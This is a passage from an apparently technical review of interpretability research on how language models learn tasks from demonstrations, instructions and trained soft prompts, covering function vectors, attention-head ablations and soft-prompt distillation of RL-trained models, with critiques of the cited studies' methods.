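The name "function vector" also suggests something more abstract than the vectors turn out to be. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, and the two were nearly orthogonal. In one example with Llama 3.1 70B, the antonym vector from open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" as the opposite of "salty" by 56 points. The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, the first character of a multiple-choice answer. Other heads represented the relation in much the same way across formats, but they had less influence on the answer. What drives the model's behaviour is thus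 closer to "answer in this way" than to "find the opposite". (The extraction method also works for instructions, as *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) explains.)

### Which heads the model needs

Induction heads and function-vector heads are rival explanations for how models learn from examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads using random sequences repeated twice, and function-vector heads using the method of Todd and colleagues. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both kinds, but heads that scored high on one measure usually scored fairly high on the other.

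Because of this correlation, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, then removed function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy.

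Earlier work favoured induction heads partly because it used a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in the models with over 345 million weights. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same difference between the two measures in three other models.

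Induction heads and function-vector heads may be related through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing induction heads was disastrous. In their two-stage account of classification, the last-token states first become separable and then, from about a third of the way through the network, align with the labels. To find out which heads drive each stage, they removed the 10% of heads in Llama 2 70B that behaved most like previous-token heads or most like induction heads:

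| Heads removed | Accuracy | Main effect on the last-token states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | – |
| Random | 79.13% | Negligible |
| Previous-token | 33.11% | Lower separability |
| Induction | 2.50% | Poorer alignment |

Guessing among the labels would give about 39% accuracy on these datasets. Without previous-token heads, the model does slightly worse than that, as expected if it could no longer tell the classes apart. An accuracy of 2.5% is far below guessing, so the model must mostly be answering with words that aren't labels.

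The conflict with Yin and Steinhardt probably comes from how the two groups chose their induction heads. Yang and colleagues scored heads on the test prompts, counting a head as an induction head if it attends to the tokens that follow earlier colons. Those tokens are the labels, which function-vector heads also attend to. Yang and colleagues didn't exclude function-vector heads, so their result shows that the model depends on heads that attend to the labels, but not that these heads work by simple induction.

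The first stage Yang and colleagues describe also isn't specific to demonstrations, since the classes were almost as separable without them. The previous-token heads therefore seem to support ordinary reading, and removing them would harm many other abilities. The second stage depends much more on the examples. When Yang and colleagues decoded the main directions of the states on film reviews, the word "negative" wasn't prominent in layer 20 but was the second most probable word in layer 21. Later layers mostly kept the directions related to the labels and removed others. Yang and colleagues sped up this filtering by keeping only the ten main directions and passing the result straight to the readout, which raised accuracy by more than 10% in some of the layers just after the change.

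### Recognising the task and learning it

To align with the labels, the model has to work out two separate things: which words count as answers (task recognition) and which answer goes with which input (task learning). Pan and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023 by altering the labels in prompts. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for each.

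Let *a* be a head's output at the last token. The head's recognition score is the length of *a*'s projection onto the space spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. Its learning score is the average of *a* · (u_correct − u_wrong) over the wrong labels, divided by the recognition score, where u_correct and u_wrong are the unembedding vectors of the correct label and a wrong label. A head that raises every label's logit equally can have a high recognition score, but its learning score is zero.

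In a toy example, let u_Joy = (1, 1, 0), u_Fear = (−1, 1, 0) and u_The = (0, 0, 1), and let the right answer be "Fear":

| | State | Joy score | Fear score | "The" score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.2, 0.5, 3) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3 | The |
| A recognition head adds (0, 3, 0) | (0.2, 3.5, 3) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3 | Joy |
| A learning head adds (−1, 0, 0) | (−0.8, 3.5, 3) | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3 | Fear |

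When Yang, Cho and Inoue removed the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama 3 8B, the share of answers that were labels, correct or not, fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered this share by only about 10 points but lowered accuracy by roughly 30 points. Recognition heads attended more to the labels in the examples, while learning heads attended more to the query. Induction heads, again scored by their attention to labels, overlapped mainly with recognition heads, which fits the drop to 2.5% in Llama 2 70B.

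Yang, Cho and Inoue also added the recognition heads' outputs to prompts without examples. This raised accuracy as much as demonstrations do, while the learning heads' outputs helped less. When the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment, the learning heads' outputs helped more. Recognition may therefore look especially important in classification because a model that doesn't know the label words can't get any answers right.

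The term "task learning" may overstate what these heads do, because a head that attends to a bad review and raises the score of "negative" could be using knowledge from pretraining. Removing the learning heads still hurt performance when the labels were digits instead of words, so their role isn't limited to familiar labels. Removing the recognition heads had little effect with digit labels. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that recognition heads are largely the same across datasets, unless the model uses other heads to recognise arbitrary labels.

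### Which new distinctions a model can learn

Xiong and colleagues created labels from the models' internal states to test learning without help from familiar categories. They recorded a state h for each sentence at one layer and chose a direction w. They gave one label to sentences with a positive dot product w · h and the other label to the rest. Some directions were principal components, ranked by how much of the variation between sentences each explains. Another was the direction that best separated the dataset's original classes. They tested eight instruction-tuned models on short descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour, and one model on four further datasets.

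With more examples, the models became better at predicting labels based on the first eight components or on the original classes. They learned labels based on the 32nd, 128th or 512th component much more slowly and less well. For the easier labels, manifold capacity in the final layer rose, and the clouds of points for the two classes became smaller and lower-dimensional, but the geometry changed little for the harder ones. Across all conditions, accuracy correlated with capacity at 0.83 and with dimension at −0.87.

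These correlations don't establish that the reorganisation causes the learning. The final state determines the next token, so any model that gives the right labels should have final states that separate by label. The difference between the directions is more informative. Each rule is a linear boundary in the model's own states, yet hundreds of examples weren't enough to make the model use the less prominent directions well.

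Xiong and colleagues then tested which of six simple learning algorithms best predicts the models' answers. A prototype learner did best. It stores only the average state of each class and gives a new sentence the label of the nearest average. If four examples of a class average (2, 0) and a fifth is at (7, 5), the learner updates the average to (3, 1) and discards the fifth example.

A network can behave much as if it compared inputs with class averages without computing those averages. The circuit that Gao and Gao describe keeps a separate entry for each example. But little in an entry affects the answer beyond the sentence's class, and each reader divides a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching entries. The circuit's outputs could therefore look much like those of a comparison with class averages.

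### When context rearranges the words themselves

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found a more direct change in how a model represents its input. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid, moved repeatedly from one word to a neighbouring one, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the list of words visited. The model had to continue the list with a word next to the last one on the grid. As the list grew, the average states of the words in the later layers took on the layout of the grid.

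They measured this with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the states of neighbouring words:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, so the energy sums the squared distances between the states of neighbouring words. Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" form a chain in that order, and their states lie on a line at 0, 5 and 1. If we count each link once, the energy is 5² + 4² = 41. If the states move to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 1² + 1² = 2. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly.

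The context didn't always override what the model had learned in pretraining. Llama normally represents the days of the week as a ring. When Park and colleagues linked the days in a different order, the original ring remained in the two strongest directions of the model's internal states, and the new one appeared in the next two. The model still learned to follow the new links, so a new arrangement can be useful without replacing the old one.

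Ordinary previous-token heads could produce part of this effect. On a walk, the word before "car" is always one of its neighbours, so adding information about the previous word to each word's state makes the states of neighbours more alike. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) tested contexts that mixed walks on two different graphs. The states represented both graphs, in separate directions, which copying local transitions alone can't easily explain. They conclude that the model infers the structure and uses induction in parallel. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often can't apply structures learned this way flexibly.

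### A known task or a new way of reading the query

Much of the evidence suggests that demonstrations select from what a model can already do. A function vector helps a model name capitals only because the weights already contain them. Gao and Gao found that some features never became usable however many examples they put in the prompt, including a word's third letter and whether a number associated with the word is odd or even. When they wrote the missing class information into the label tokens by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The lookup mechanism could therefore handle such a rule, but the model hadn't supplied the class information.

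Small models are similarly weak at rules about numbers. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave Pythia models four examples of a rule such as "A if the two numbers add up to more than 7, otherwise B". On one set of rules, the 410-million-weight model got 54.6% right, barely better than guessing. Some heads that responded to the demonstrated rule favoured the wrong answer, and removing six of them raised accuracy to 61.4%. However, four examples can fit more than one rule, so no model could get every answer right.

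Demonstrations with invented labels attach new words to a distinction the model already makes between pleasant and unpleasant sentences. This differs from selecting a known task, because no task from pretraining maps pleasant evenings to "foo". In Xiong and colleagues' results, too, the models learned new labels mainly for distinctions that were already prominent in their states.

The best evidence that demonstrations also change how the model encodes the query comes from the peak in sentence-level capacity near layer 12 and from tasks with hidden maps. Park and colleagues' result is the most vivid, but it may not carry over to ordinary demonstrations. In a long walk through a hidden map, the current word has already appeared many times next to the neighbours that now define it, whereas the sentence about the blood test appears only once, and the model can relate it to the examples only through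 its meaning.

Zhang and colleagues blocked attention from the query's content tokens to soft prompts. Doing the same with demonstrations would show whether the model needs the changed encoding to solve the task.

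## How written instructions differ from demonstrations

When a prompt contains only an instruction, the attention heads that link labels to examples have no labels or examples to link. Yet an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" can make a model answer "Cairo" to "Egypt" about as reliably as ten worked examples do. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether both kinds of prompt lead to the same representation of the task. They found that the two involve mostly different sets of heads, with some overlap.

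### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

Todd and colleagues found their function-vector heads by shuffling the labels in a prompt and then restoring one head's output at a time. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues needed other prompts that resemble an instruction but say nothing about the task. They used three kinds, shown here for the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term":

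| Baseline | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Tokens about as probable under the model as those of the instruction | cabbage(path_info === |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia passages of similar length and probability | The adult cattle egret |
| Another task | Instructions of similar length and probability for a different task | Provide the plural version |

The rest of the procedure has three steps:

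1. Show Llama 3.1 405B some input-output pairs and ask for ten instructions. Twenty repetitions give about 200 short candidates per task, and another twenty give a set of longer ones.
2. Keep the five instructions that work best for the model under study.
3. Find the top 20 heads and build the function vector as Todd and colleagues did, using 100 prompts that the model answers correctly and 25 baseline prompts, and averaging each head's effect over tasks, baselines and instruction lengths.

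The 50 datasets came from Todd and colleagues and covered tasks such as antonyms, translation, capital cities and picking the animal from a list of objects. Davidson and colleagues left out six others, including sentiment and news topics, because the generated instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer. Their results therefore don't cover tasks like the emotion task, where the instruction has to list the labels.

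The study covered twelve models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 8 billion weights each. They included base models and post-trained models, which were trained further to follow instructions and behave as assistants.

### What the vector restores

These are the average accuracies of the four main models without any function vector:

| Model | Query alone | Five best instructions | Ten demonstrations | Ten shuffled demonstrations |
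|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15% | 71% | 75% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 11% | 83% | 79% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 77% | 82% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8% | 85% | 85% | 18% |

Adding the instruction vector to the query alone, about a third of the way through the network, raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. One vector therefore restores much, but not all, of what the instruction provides. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved far less, partly because of the choice of layer. In that model, the instruction vector worked best at layer 15 of 32, while the demonstration vector worked best at layer 8.

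Demonstration vectors reached higher accuracy when added to shuffled demonstrations than instruction vectors did when added to the query alone. But the first test is easier, because shuffled demonstrations still show the format and the kind of answer the task calls for, while the query alone shows neither. Each kind of vector did worse in the other's test, and accuracy fell more for the instruction vectors.

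Adding both vectors at the same layer worked better than adding either one alone, except in the base Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors may carry different information, or two vectors may simply steer the model more strongly than one. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. In some models and tests this worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain comes from stronger steering. The control did less well when they chose the best layer for each model or tested a vector in the other's setting, so the two vectors may still carry some complementary information.

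Averaging the vectors instead of adding them avoids most of this problem, because the average of two vectors is never longer than the longer of the two. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) did this with Idefics2, a model that processes both images and text. Across six tasks, averaging an instruction vector into the example-based vector reduced both the number of examples needed and the vector's variation between sets of examples. A longer vector can't easily explain these improvements, but averaging two noisy estimates of the same vector would also reduce the variation.

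### Different heads, with some overlap

In both versions of Llama 3.2 3B, 7 of the top 20 heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for demonstrations, compared with 4 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The overlap is small but well above chance. The models have 672 and 1,024 heads, respectively, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.6 and 0.4 heads on average.

The shared heads tend to be in the later layers. Their outputs are also more similar under the two kinds of prompt in later layers than in earlier ones. In the base models, the heads that matter only for instructions are on average several layers deeper than those that matter only for demonstrations. After post-training, the two groups are at almost the same depth.

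The effect of instructions is also less concentrated in a few strong heads. In the four main models, the top 20 demonstration heads had between 2.2 and 4.8 times the average effect of the top 20 instruction heads. The ratio was smaller for the top 100. Davidson and colleagues infer that more heads contribute to interpreting an instruction than to interpreting demonstrations.

Measuring one component at a time may miss part of how a model processes an instruction. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) found that the state of the instruction's last token contains enough information to convey the instruction. Copying this state at several layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of copying it at each layer separately. If attention heads combine in the same way, a head that contributes only alongside others would score low in a test that restores it alone.

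The low overlap may also be due to the two searches' different baselines. A head that signals only that the answer is a city adds little to demonstrations with shuffled capitals, which already indicate a city. The same head could score highly when the baseline replaces the instruction with "The adult cattle egret", which gives no hint of a city. The searches could therefore pick different heads even if the model used each head the same way under both prompts. Using demonstrations of a different task as the baseline would make the comparison fairer.

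A method without these baselines also found a separation. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiplied every head's output by a trainable number between 0 and 1 while keeping the model's weights frozen. To separate the two kinds of prompt, they trained these gates to minimise

loss on the format to keep − loss on the format to forget

They used five simple word tasks for training and tested the gates on a sixth, all in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. When the gates had learned to suppress demonstrations, accuracy with demonstrations fell to zero on the new task, while accuracy with instructions usually stayed well above zero. The reverse experiment gave a similar result. On turning singular nouns into plurals, for instance:

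| Gates trained to | Accuracy with demonstrations | Accuracy with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| (no gates) | 98% | 98% |
| Keep demonstrations, forget instructions | 92% | 0% |
| Keep instructions, forget demonstrations | 0% | 21% |

The last row shows that the separation is incomplete, since suppressing demonstrations also removed most of the model's ability to follow the instruction. Instructions still worked in three of the six tasks, and demonstrations in four. Nam and colleagues suggest that some heads both identify the task and carry it out.

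In other experiments, a model often had several sets of heads that were each sufficient for a task, and 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one of the repeated runs. The gates therefore show that a model can follow one kind of prompt while its ability to follow the other is disabled, but not that it normally uses separate heads for the two.

### Exchanging heads and activations

Davidson and colleagues also built two kinds of mixed function vectors. The first added up the average outputs of the heads that matter for instructions, measured on prompts with demonstrations. The second used the heads that matter for demonstrations, measured on prompts with instructions. Both worked less well than ordinary function vectors, but the first lost less accuracy than the second in most tests. The exception was the test with shuffled demonstrations in base models. Vectors built from the heads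 with the weakest effects did nothing, so the mixtures' partial success depended on the choice of heads.

They explain the asymmetry with the heads' average effects, which were as follows in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (in percentage points of probability for the right answer):

| Heads | Effect with demonstrations | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for demonstrations | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Top 20 for instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

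The instruction heads have an effect of 0.37 in the demonstration setting, about twice the 0.19 effect of the demonstration heads in the instruction setting. Davidson and colleagues conclude from this that following instructions uses heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. They take this as a sign that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability.

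But top heads have larger effects in the demonstration setting anyway. In that setting, the instruction heads achieve 25% of the effect of the best heads (0.37 of 1.47). In the instruction setting, the demonstration heads achieve 28% (0.19 of 0.67). In the other three main models, the figures are 21% and 50%, 16% and 37%, and 23% and 33%. By this measure the demonstration heads transfer better, which is the opposite of the paper's explanation. Davidson and colleagues argue that scale isn't responsible, because the median head has a larger effect with instructions. But the median head's effect is only about a thousandth of a percentage point, so it gives no indication of the scale for the top 20. The asymmetry in accuracy remains, but these scores don't explain it.

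### What post-training changes

Instruction vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in most base models. OLMo 2 7B's developers released a version after each stage of post-training, so the stages can be compared. Its instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses, and again after preference tuning, which trains the model to favour better responses over worse ones. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. Demonstration vectors worked in all four versions.

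Instruction vectors from post-trained models also transferred to three base models, where they raised accuracy almost as much as in the post-trained versions they came from. These base models must therefore already be able to use such a vector, even if they don't produce an equally good one from the instruction. In the Llama 3.2 models, the transferred vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

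Davidson and colleagues write that base models can learn from demonstrations but need post-training to follow instructions, a sharper division than their own accuracies support. With its five best instructions, the base OLMo model reached 82%, compared with 84% after all post-training. This comparison may overstate the base model's ability, because the instructions were the best of about 200 phrasings and a base model could be more sensitive to wording. On these simple tasks, post-training seems to have changed how the model represents an instruction more than whether it can follow one. Post-training also didn't change the number of heads that instructions share with demonstrations, so Davidson and colleagues suggest that it adds another mechanism rather than adapting the one for demonstrations.

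### Heads that name the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* found far more overlap by searching for different heads, those whose outputs decode to words for the task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one head in layer 16 produced "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of countries with their capitals. Over 17 tasks, instructions and demonstrations shared 73% of such heads on average. These heads are largely distinct from the function-vector heads.

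The paper then copied the heads' average outputs into prompts that contained only the query. Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

The criterion is loose, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten words is on a list of task words in a tenth of the prompts. It also counts only prompts that led to correct answers. But the copying experiment doesn't depend on counting heads, and is good evidence that the two kinds of prompt produce interchangeable signals somewhere in the model. Both results could hold if the model identifies the task in different ways depending on the kind of prompt, then uses some of the same heads to represent and perform it.

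Identifying the task is harder with demonstrations, because they can fit more than one rule. In one experiment, the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 fit both "pick the even number", the intended rule, and "pick the first number". The model never picked the even number. When the second example was changed to [3, 4] → 4, which rules out "pick the first number", the model picked the even number 94% of the time. In a similar test with products and their makers, ambiguous examples weakened the task-naming heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the competing one. An instruction can state the rule directly, but accuracy also depends on its wording. On an antonym task, accuracy varied by up to a factor of four between prompts, and prompts that led to correct answers activated the task-naming heads more strongly.

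### Relevant instructions and the encoding of the text

All of these experiments concern how a model represents the task. An instruction might also improve how it represents the text to be processed, for example by making signs of emotion more prominent after a question about emotion. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy expected relevant instructions to do this and irrelevant ones not to. They wrote five instructions for each of four kinds of task. Here are some of the results from their classifiers on averaged token states, all for the last layer:

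| Dataset and model | No prefix | Random words | Toxicity instructions | Sentiment instructions | Topic instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, GPT-2 (F1 score) | 60.25 | 59.28 | 59.63 | 59.64 | 59.84 |
| Film reviews, BERT (accuracy) | 86.90 | 87.07 | 87.05 | 87.28 | 86.95 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa (accuracy) | 90.73 | 90.51 | 90.17 | 90.48 | 90.53 |
| News topics, BERT (accuracy) | 90.37 | 90.36 | 90.46 | 90.43 | 90.38 |

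The relevant instruction performed best only for film reviews with BERT. For toxic comments with GPT-2, it did worse than instructions about sentiment or topic. All the differences were below one point. A second measure, based on whether clusters of nearby texts share a label, also showed no consistent benefit from relevance.

The main test averaged the states at the instruction's tokens together with those at the text's, which makes the GPT-2 results harder to interpret. Because of causal masking, the states at the instruction tokens are the same for every text, but their share of the average depends on the text's length. After a ten-token instruction, a ten-token comment makes up half of the average and a ninety-token comment makes up 90%. This could have lowered GPT-2's scores even if the instruction didn't change how the model encoded the comments.

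In one experiment with BERT, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy left out the instruction's tokens, which makes the average comparable to the sentence-level state. The instruction's relevance still didn't predict the quality of the representation. On film reviews, instructions about topic did slightly better than those about sentiment in the second-to-last layer.

These results agree with those of Kirsanov and colleagues, who found that instructions had a weak effect on sentence-level capacity across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The agreement is more convincing because the studies used different measures and very different models. However, neither study included post-trained models. Post-training changes which heads respond to an instruction, so it might also make instructions change how the model encodes the text.

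### No single mechanism for prompts in words

A monitor that looks for a known function vector could miss the same task when a user presents it differently. Davidson and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to track which task a model has inferred, particularly when a prompt mixes formats or a user deliberately disguises the task. *PRISM* (2026) attempts more general monitoring by using a second model to list the instructions a language model is following, based only on activations recorded while the answer is being generated. This approach might work across formats, because the heads that name the task produce a similar signal for instructions and demonstrations. But success with written instructions wouldn't guarantee success when examples alone convey the task.

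Instructions and demonstrations both consist of ordinary words, but they engage partly different heads and affect the encoding of the text differently. In the sentence-level states of the early and middle layers, an instruction resembles a soft prompt more than it resembles demonstrations, since neither an instruction nor a soft prompt produces the clear peak near layer 12. The peak is therefore not a general feature of natural-language prompts, and its absence under a soft prompt doesn't by itself show what training a prompt with gradient descent changes.

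## How trained soft prompts act inside the model

Zhang and colleagues trained soft prompts to make a frozen model write thousands of tokens of reasoning the way an improved version of itself would, whereas a soft prompt for classifying emotions only has to influence a single word. They then examined one of their prompts in detail to find out how it works.

### Imitating a model improved by reinforcement learning

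Reinforcement learning improves a language model by letting it attempt problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed, for example because the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. This changes the model's weights. Some developers publish the model from before this stage as well as the one from after it, and Zhang and colleagues used pairs like these from many model families. The earlier model was the student and the later one the teacher. They froze the student and trained a soft prompt to make up the difference:

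1. Collect the teacher's responses to questions from one field, such as mathematics, and keep those that pass an automatic check.
2. Insert 256 vectors at the start of the student's system message, the part of the context that comes before the user's question.
3. Adjust only these vectors, to raise the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's responses.

No reward enters this training. Zhang and colleagues measured success by recovery, the share of the teacher's improvement that the prompt restores:

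recovery = (student with prompt − student) / (teacher − student)

These are four of their 23 settings, with scores in percent:

| Student and task | Student | Teacher | Student with prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B, mathematics | 76.53 | 90.21 | 89.67 | 96% |
| MiMo-7B, programming | 50.17 | 52.87 | 52.55 | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B, fixing bugs in real software | 24.90 | 44.05 | 45.65 | 108% |
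| Qwen3.6-27B, command-line tasks | 43.45 | 46.07 | 48.69 | 200% |

Recovery was at least 90% in 22 settings, and in 15 of those the prompted student matched or beat its teacher. Recovery fell below 90% only for MiMo-7B on programming, where the teacher's training questions weren't public.

The ratio exaggerates some successes. In the last row, the teacher is only 2.62 points better than the student, so small random differences can change the recovery a lot. Zhang and colleagues also report whichever checkpoint scores best on the benchmarks they use for the comparison. In an earlier run with GPT-OSS, recovery peaked at 92.6% then fell to 85.7% by the end of training, so choosing the checkpoint this way can raise the reported recovery by several points. These problems can't explain a rise from 24.90% to 45.65% on software bugs.

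Far fewer than 256 vectors can produce most of the gain. On the GPT-OSS maths task, 2 vectors recovered 51% of it, 8 recovered 74% and 32 recovered 90%. Going from 256 to 512 lowered recovery from 93% to 88%. A LoRA with slightly more trainable parameters than the 256-vector prompt did about as well as the prompt (95.7% against 96.1%). In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), soft prompts produced larger safety gains than LoRA at all seven learning rates tested on two small Llama models. LoRA's large advantage over prefix-tuning in the experiments with one example per class therefore doesn't hold in general.

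One explanation is that these students were already close to their teachers. If reinforcement learning mainly made the student use its existing skills more reliably, a soft prompt could do much the same, like the prefixes that selected pretrained tasks in Petrov and colleagues' experiments. The high recovery fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because no one has shown that these teachers learned nothing new.

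### What one maths prompt changes in the output

Zhang and colleagues then analysed the maths prompt for GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B. They took 100 questions not used in training, 60 from the AIME competition and 40 from the MATH-500 benchmark. The teacher, the student and the prompted student each answered every question twice, giving 600 answers. The researchers then ran every model on these same answers, without generating new text, and compared its next-token prediction at each position with the teacher's.

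They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the teacher gives token v the probability T(v) and another model gives it A(v), then

KL = Σ T(v) · ln( T(v) / A(v) )

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. Suppose that after an intermediate result, the teacher continues with "But" 60% of the time and "So" 40% of the time, while the student's probabilities are 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.6 · ln 3 + 0.4 · ln 0.5 = 0.38. A prompt that moves the student to 50% and 50% lowers it to 0.02.

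On the teacher's answers, the soft prompt reduced the average divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, a reduction of 86.8%. The reduction was 86.5% on answers by the student and by the prompted student, so it doesn't depend on the source of the text. The random vectors that training started from reduced the divergence by only 2%, so the effect comes from the trained values rather than from having 256 extra positions in the context.

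KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between two predictions, so closing 86.8% of the divergence doesn't mean that the probabilities moved 86.8% of the way. In the example with "But" and "So", the prompt closed 95% of the divergence by moving the probabilities three quarters of the way. If all the differences behind the 86.8% figure had shrunk by the same proportion, the probabilities would have moved a little under two thirds of the way.

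Zhang and colleagues examined the 2,000 positions where the prompt most increased the probability of the answer's next token, and the 2,000 where it most reduced that probability. The most common tokens were the question mark, "But" and "Check" among the increases, and paragraph breaks, "So" and "Thus" among the decreases. The student tends to state a result and continue with "Thus", but with the prompt it more often writes something that questions the result first, as the teacher does.

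This describes how the text changes, but not whether the extra checks find mistakes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested whether a favoured token matters for accuracy. They used reinforcement learning to train a single vector that they added to the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every position. The vector mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Inserting "To" by hand at the start of the answer raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The equivalent test for the maths prompt would be to insert "But" or "Check" after intermediate results in the unprompted student's answers and let the student continue.

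### Written instructions with the same aim

If the soft prompt's message were simply "check your work", writing that instruction in the same place should have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues tried three instructions and also raised the model's reasoning effort, a setting in its prompt template:

| Change to the student's context | Share of the divergence closed |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 86.8% |
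| Instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
| Longer instruction that also asks for a second method and edge cases | 1.6% |
| Instruction to read the problem carefully and answer | 1.1% |
| High reasoning effort instead of medium | 0.0% |

The best instruction did only one percentage point better than the neutral instruction to read carefully. Similarly, *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) reports that ordinary phrases sometimes changed individual answers to logic problems but did not reproduce the transfer seen with trained prefixes.

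Zhang and colleagues conclude that the soft prompt has not learned a message that can be put into words. Three handwritten instructions are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the measure favours the soft prompt, which was trained to predict the teacher's exact tokens, including those that are a matter of style. A student that checked every result but wrote "Wait" where the teacher writes "But" would still have a high divergence. The comparison also omits accuracy, so the 2.1% figure may understate how much the instructions improved the answers.

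### Which tokens attend to the prompt

To compare the direct route with the one through the encoding of the question, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the prompt from some of the tokens. They used 60 of the answers, cut to the first 4,096 response tokens, and measured how much of the prompt's improvement in divergence remained:

| Tokens that can attend to the soft prompt | Improvement kept |
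|---|---|
| Response tokens only | 80% |
| Input tokens only | 33% |
| None | About 1% |

Most of the effect therefore survives when the encoding of the question can't change. But the 80% attributed to the direct route also includes some indirect effects, because a response token that has attended to the prompt can pass information from it to later response tokens.

The two shares add up to 113%, possibly because the routes partly duplicate each other. The total could also exceed 100% because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the teacher, so the first part of a shift towards the teacher reduces it more than the last part. The square root of the divergence is a rough measure of distance. On that scale, the response tokens account for about 71% of the shift and the input tokens for about 25%, or about 96% in total.

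These results come from one soft prompt for one model, without confidence intervals, and Zhang and colleagues call the finer comparisons tentative. The large difference between 80% and 33% is probably real for this prompt, but whether it holds for prompts in other fields is unknown. For example, the encoding of the input might matter more when the hard part is understanding a long question.

### More than one constant bias

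Zhang and colleagues tested whether the prompt pushes all response tokens in the same direction by the same amount, as it would if every response token gave the same attention weights to the prompt's vectors. Working in layer 5, with only response tokens able to attend to the prompt, they replaced the prompt's contribution to each response token with the average contribution over all response tokens.

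In an invented example, a token at the end of a calculation receives a push of (2, 0) from the prompt, and a token in the middle of a sentence receives (0, 2). Averaging gives both tokens (1, 1), which keeps the average push the same but loses the distinction between the two situations. If the push had been (1, 1) everywhere to begin with, averaging would have changed nothing.

With averaging, the share of the improvement retained fell from 80% to 28%. So the maths prompt doesn't work as a constant bias in layer 5, and most of its effect depends on affecting different tokens differently. This makes sense for a prompt that promotes checking, since "Check" is a useful continuation after an intermediate result but not in the middle of an equation.

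The test doesn't show whether the prompt's effect differs between tokens in direction or only in size. For example, a prompt could add (1, 1) in full at the end of a calculation and hardly at all elsewhere. Averaging would still destroy this bias, even though its direction never changes. One could separate the two possibilities by keeping each token's total attention to the prompt and averaging only how it divides that attention among the 256 vectors.

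A Cartridge, a prefix related to a soft prompt, is a small set of trained keys and values that replaces a long document in the context. In *Learned Structure in Cartridges*, Diaz (2025) found that the keys mainly route attention and the values hold most of the learned content. Keys trained for one task could replace those for another with little loss. A soft prompt is more constrained, because the frozen model computes both its keys and its values from the same trained vectors.

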